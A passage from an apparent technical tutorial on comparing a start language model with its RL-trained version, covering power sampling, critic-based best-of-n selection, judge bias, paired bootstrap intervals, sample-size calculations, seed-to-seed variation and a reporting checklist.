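| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 20.8% | 23.3% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from training. On AIME, it gave no consistent improvement over ordinary sampling. There, 22% of its answers ended without a result, compared with 12% for ordinary sampling, and more got stuck in repetition. Power sampling favours likely text, and repetitive text is easy to predict, so the method may also favour repetition.

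The choice of start model may explain some of the disagreement. One of Karan and Du's models was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose scores also rise sharply with better prompts and even with random rewards, so it may be unusually easy to improve without new knowledge. The later results are evidence against the idea that training only favours the start model's most likely answers. They aren't conclusive, because ten rewrites per block may approximate the intended probabilities poorly, especially for long answers.

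Power sampling also takes a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues used 16 blocks with ten rewrites each. Each rewrite replaces, on average, half of the text so far, so producing an answer that fills all 16 blocks means generating more than 40 times its length. A fair comparison would let the start model use the same number of tokens for a majority vote, or for best-of-n where a critic exists. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Talwar and colleagues in which best-of-n recovered most of power sampling's gains.

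### Why reliability is a real gain

Even if the sharpening argument is right about nearly every problem on a test, it concerns only what a model can do at least once in many attempts. Most users need to know what it will do in a single attempt. In the running example, the start model solves an easy problem half the time, but a user without a critic can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. After training, nine answers in ten are right, and the user benefits without checking anything.

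The wrong attempts that Yang examined support the same conclusion. In many of them, the start model wrote down the decisive step but failed to follow it through. A physics examiner would treat following it through as part of knowing how to solve the problem. Whether to call the improvement a new ability is partly a matter of definition, but more attempts alone don't provide it, because a selector still has to find the successful one.

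However, when rare successes are valuable and easy to check, a modest gain in the success rate of single attempts may not make up for losing some of the starting model's rare solutions.

Making a model more reliable can also help it gain new abilities later. Suppose a task has two steps, and the start model succeeds at each 1% of the time, so it completes the whole task once in 10,000 attempts. A training run with groups of 16 attempts would need about 22,000 groups to expect 35 that contain a success. If training on the separate steps first raises each success rate to 50%, the model completes the whole task a quarter of the time, and 36 groups are enough. Training on the steps would look like pure sharpening, because the start model could already perform both, but it would make training on the whole task practical.

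## A full comparison worked through

Suppose a researcher has trained the start model from the running example and wants to report how much the training helped. The researcher first settles on a claim, because the later choices depend on it. The model's users have a critic that accepts or rejects answers, so the researcher decides to test whether training still helps when both models can use that critic. The main result will be the trained model's score minus the start model's score, both measured with the critic.

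Writing this down before generating any test answers stops the researcher from later choosing whichever difference looks best. In the study of image generation, Bhatnagar wrote a plan that set one main test, the critic, a budget of 16 images and the start model's settings before generating any test images. Bhatnagar decided on the first large check by human judges only after seeing the result of the main test, and so reported that check as exploratory.

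### The budget

Each model may make up to 30 attempts per problem and submits the first answer that the critic accepts. A higher limit would hardly improve either score, because the critic's false acceptances cap both. The start model uses an average of 3.0 attempts per problem and the trained model 2.9. At the earlier prices of $0.01 per attempt and $0.002 per critic call, the start model costs about 3.6 cents per problem and the trained model about 3.5 cents.

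Equal limits lead to almost equal spending in this case. If the trained model wrote longer answers, the researcher would have to match tokens or money instead. The cost of training doesn't affect the scores, but readers need it to work out the break-even point for their own use.

### The critic and the final judge

Both models use the same critic, which must be one that users will actually have. The comparison uses the critic only to select answers, so neither model receives its verdicts. The final score comes from an answer key, which plays no part in the selection.

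Many tasks have no answer key, so the choice of judge can decide the result. For each of 398 prompts, Bhatnagar compared a single image from the trained model with an image that a critic had picked from 16 by the start model. People and two automatic judges judged the images.

| Judge | Start model, best of 16 | Trained model, one image | Start minus trained (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 |
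| Object detector | 59.5% | 70.4% | −10.8 |
| Vision-language model | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 |

(Bhatnagar computed the differences before rounding.) The detector, which was similar to the program that supplied the training reward, accepted 90% of the trained model's correct images but only 79% of the start model's. The vision-language model, which answers questions about images, was similar to the critic. It accepted 35% of the start model's wrong images and 19% of the trained model's, probably because the critic had already favoured images with mistakes that such models miss. The judge should therefore be a different kind of system from both the training reward and the critic, or people should check the selected answers.

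Even if a judge has no such bias, evaluating the winner requires scores that weren't used to pick it. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) proves that when a judge scores every answer several times and the selection rule uses all of those scores, no estimate from them alone can be unbiased in general. Holding back one score per answer from the selection, or scoring the winner once more, solves the problem.

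### Settings

The researcher still has to choose the prompt, the temperature, the limit on attempts and, if the critic gives numerical scores, the threshold for accepting an answer. Making these choices requires a set of problems separate from the final test.

Every test score contains some luck, and the setting with the highest score has usually been lucky. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) proves that the highest of several noisy scores overstates performance on average. Suppose ten temperatures are equally good, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest score will overstate performance by about 2.3 points on average. That is nearly as large as the 2.5-point difference between the two models with the critic, so tuning only one model on the test problems could create that difference or hide it.

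Bhatnagar used 87 separate prompts to choose the start model's guidance, a setting that controls how closely an image follows its prompt. Bhatnagar chose the value that gave the best results for best-of-16, since the best value for a single image might have been different. The default value gave almost the same results.

Training length is also a setting. *MLToolBench* (2026), a study of agents for machine-learning work, tested the final version from every training run and did not use test scores to choose among versions or runs.

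All four scores should come from the same problems, machines and software. One of Hou's trained models scored 52.6% on problems held out from the training set and 44.4% on the official test, so testing two equally good models on different sets could create a gap of about eight points between them. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, accuracy on AIME 2024 varied by up to 8% for one model and 6% for another.

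Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to make scores steadier and gives an example with true-or-false questions. At temperature 1, the model's chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature 0, the model is always right on half of them and always wrong on the rest. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and averaging repeated attempts can't reduce it.

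### One pool of attempts per problem

The researcher now draws 30 attempts at every problem from each model, then runs the critic on all of them and grades them with the answer key. These attempts are enough to compute the score at every limit from 1 to 30 without further sampling.

Suppose a problem's pool contains N attempts, of which the critic accepts a, and r of the accepted ones are right. If a user had drawn only n of the N attempts, in random order, the first accepted answer would be equally likely to be any of the a. The problem's average score at a limit of n is therefore

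(r/a) × (1 − C(N − a, n) / C(N, n)).

The second factor is the chance that the critic accepts at least one of the n attempts. It is calculated with the unbiased pass@k estimator, counting accepted attempts instead of correct ones. If the critic accepts 16 of the 30 attempts at a problem and 13 of those are correct, the problem scores 0.43 at a limit of one attempt, 0.64 at two, 0.78 at four and 0.81 at 30.

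A critic that ranks answers needs a different formula. With the attempts in order from the lowest critic score to the highest, the one in position i is the best of n random attempts with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n).

The score at n is the sum of these probabilities over the right attempts. Suppose the critic ranks the only right attempt second out of four. The score is then 0.25 for one attempt, 0.33 for best-of-2, 0.25 for best-of-3 and 0 for best-of-4. Bhatnagar averaged over all possible subsets in this way, which adds no further noise. The exact calculation is more complicated for majority votes, so it is easier to draw subsets at random, as Mirzaei did.

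The same pool also gives each model's single-attempt score without the critic, which is the share of all 30 attempts that are correct. This assumes one temperature suits both uses. If single attempts score better at a lower temperature on the tuning problems, the researcher needs a second, smaller pool sampled at that temperature.

### The four cells

| | One attempt, no critic | Up to 30 attempts, critic selects |
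|---|---|---|
| Start model | 27.5% | 50.5% |
| Trained model | 46.0% | 53.0% |

A reader can find three different "gains from training" in this table:

| Who has the critic | Calculation | Gain (points) | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 46.0 − 27.5 | +18.5 | Training gives a better single answer |
| Start model only | 46.0 − 50.5 | −4.5 | Selecting with this critic beats training without it |
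| Both models | 53.0 − 50.5 | +2.5 | Training still helps users who have this critic |

How much training adds depends on whether a critic is already in use, so none of these is the single true gain. The critic adds 23 points to the start model's score but only 7 to the trained model's. Training and selection correct some of the same errors, mostly on easy problems that the start model gets right half the time, so whichever is added second has fewer to correct.

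The −4.5 points are relevant to someone who must choose between the training and the extra attempts. They do not mean that training made the model worse. For a user who has the critic anyway, the relevant figure is +2.5 points. Giving the critic only to the trained model would produce a gain of 25.5 points, most of it from the critic's selection.

The table also says nothing about new abilities, because testing for those requires an oracle.

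Bhatnagar reports the same four scores for real models, counting an image as correct only if both automatic judges accepted it. The start model scored 41.2% with one image and 58.8% with best-of-16, and the trained model scored 68.0% and 77.8%. The trained model therefore led by 26.8 points when each model made one image, by 9.3 points when only the start model used best-of-16 with the critic, and by 19.0 points when both did. In this case, the choice of comparison changes the size of the benefit from training but not its direction. The human judges did not check the trained model's best-of-16 images, so the 19.0-point lead depends on the automatic judges alone.

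### Paired intervals

Because the researcher tested both models on the same problems, they can subtract the scores problem by problem. A test that happens to contain many hard problems lowers both models' scores, and subtraction removes much of this shared effect. According to Miller's formula, this pairing halves the variance of the difference if the two models' scores vary equally across problems and have a correlation of 0.5.

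The bootstrap turns these paired differences into an interval:

1. Draw problems at random from the test, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original. Some problems will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Calculate the four scores and their differences on this new set, using the same draw for both models.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times. Mirzaei used 10,000 repetitions.
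4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

When the program draws a problem, it has to keep all of that problem's attempts together. Treating thirty attempts at one problem as thirty independent problems would make the interval much too narrow. Related problems should also stay together. MGSM, for example, contains 250 questions, each in ten languages. When Miller treated each question and its translations as one group, the standard error was 1.9 times as large as when he treated all 2,500 items as independent.

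### How many problems

The simplest case has one graded answer per model on each problem. The difference is then +1 if only the trained model is right, −1 if only the start model is right and 0 if they agree. If the models disagree on a share d of the problems and the average difference is δ, the standard error with n problems is

√((d − δ²) / n).

In the running example, the two models' selected answers would disagree on about 22% of problems, and planning for a quarter leaves some margin. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so an interval around a difference of 0.025 excludes zero only if

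n > 1.96² × (0.25 − 0.025²) / 0.025² ≈ 1,530.

About 1,500 problems is three times as many as MATH-500 contains and fifty times as many as AIME 2024. Even then, if the true difference is 2.5 points, the measured difference will be smaller about half the time, and the interval will then include zero. For an 80% chance of excluding zero, the researcher has to replace 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84, which raises the number of problems needed to about 3,100. Fewer than 60 problems would give the same chance of detecting the 18.5-point difference in single attempts.

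In Bhatnagar's first human check, the formula gives nearly the same interval as the bootstrap. People gave the two images different verdicts on 96 of the 398 prompts and favoured the trained model on 59 of those. The difference is (59 − 37)/398, or 5.5 points, and the formula gives an interval of about 4.8 points to each side. The study's bootstrap interval ran from 0.8 to 10.3 points. In a second check, a larger critic narrowed the gap to 2.3 points, with an interval from 7.0 points in the trained model's favour to 2.5 in the start model's. This many prompts were enough to detect a gap of 5.5 points but not one of 2.3.

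The two models may still differ in quality when the interval includes zero. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that the test may just have too few problems to detect a gap of that size.

The pool can reduce the number of problems needed. When 13 of a problem's 16 accepted answers are right, the researcher can record a score of 0.81 instead of the 0 or 1 from a single selection, which removes much of the random variation. In the running example, roughly 250 problems would then be enough for an interval that just excludes zero, compared with 1,500. The reduction will usually be smaller in real tests, because the effect of training normally varies more across problems than it does in the example, which has only two kinds of problem.

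Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated how much pairing and averaging help on HumanEval's 164 problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, two typical models had to differ by about 11 points for a significant result. Pairing alone reduced this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging over many answers reduced it to between 2 and 4. Averaging removes only the variation between answers to the same problem. The variation from the choice of test problems remains, however many attempts each model makes.

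### Variation between training runs

All these intervals describe one trained model. Repeating the training with a different random seed would produce a different model with a different score. Using more attempts and more problems measures the first model more precisely, but gives no information about how the next one would score.

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce very different scores. In *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?*, Pant, Tonmoy and Fu (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model four times on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, with the same GRPO settings but a different seed each time. The four models scored 43.2%, 47.0%, 7.7% and 7.7%. The average, 26.4%, is not close to any of these scores, and reporting only the best run would have hidden that two of the four runs failed.

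Other methods are more stable. Three runs of reinforcement learning in *MLToolBench* produced agents that scored 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8%, a standard deviation of 1.0 points. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between runs was about twice as large as the error bar researchers usually report.

Even a standard deviation of 1.0 points matters for a gain of 2.5. With 1,500 problems and one graded answer each, the standard error from the problems and answers is about 1.3 points. Adding the variation between runs gives

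√(1.3² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.6 points,

so the interval extends about 3.2 points to each side and includes zero again. With a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, it would extend about 10 points to each side. Only more training runs can reduce this part of the uncertainty. The start model adds nothing to it, because it is the same model every time, but a comparison of two training methods has to allow for variation on both sides.

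Runs also differ in which problems they improve. For problems that the start models rarely solved, Duan split the variation in gains into three parts. Between 28% and 36% was common to runs from the same start model, only 5% to 7% came from the limited number of attempts, and the rest, more than half, was specific to the individual run. Some of this last part reflects real differences in data and algorithms, since different groups produced most of the runs.

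Whether one training run is enough depends on the claim. A company that will deploy this trained model can rely on the interval for that model. A researcher who recommends the training method to others needs several runs and should report each result. A developer who trains several models and keeps the best should use the tuning problems to choose it, and should include the discarded runs in the training cost.

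### What to report

A report of such a comparison should state:

- the claim, the main difference that tests it, and whether the researcher chose that difference before seeing any test results
- what the start model had already learned, and the data, feedback and cost of the training under test
- the prompt, temperature, token limit, hardware and software for each score
- the limit on attempts, and the average number of attempts, tokens and critic calls that each model used
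- the critic, its error rates on each model's answers, and whether users will have it
- the final judge, and how it differs from the critic and the training reward
- which problems the researcher used for tuning, and how many settings they tried for each model
- all four scores, the number of test problems and a paired interval for each difference
- the number of training runs and the score of each
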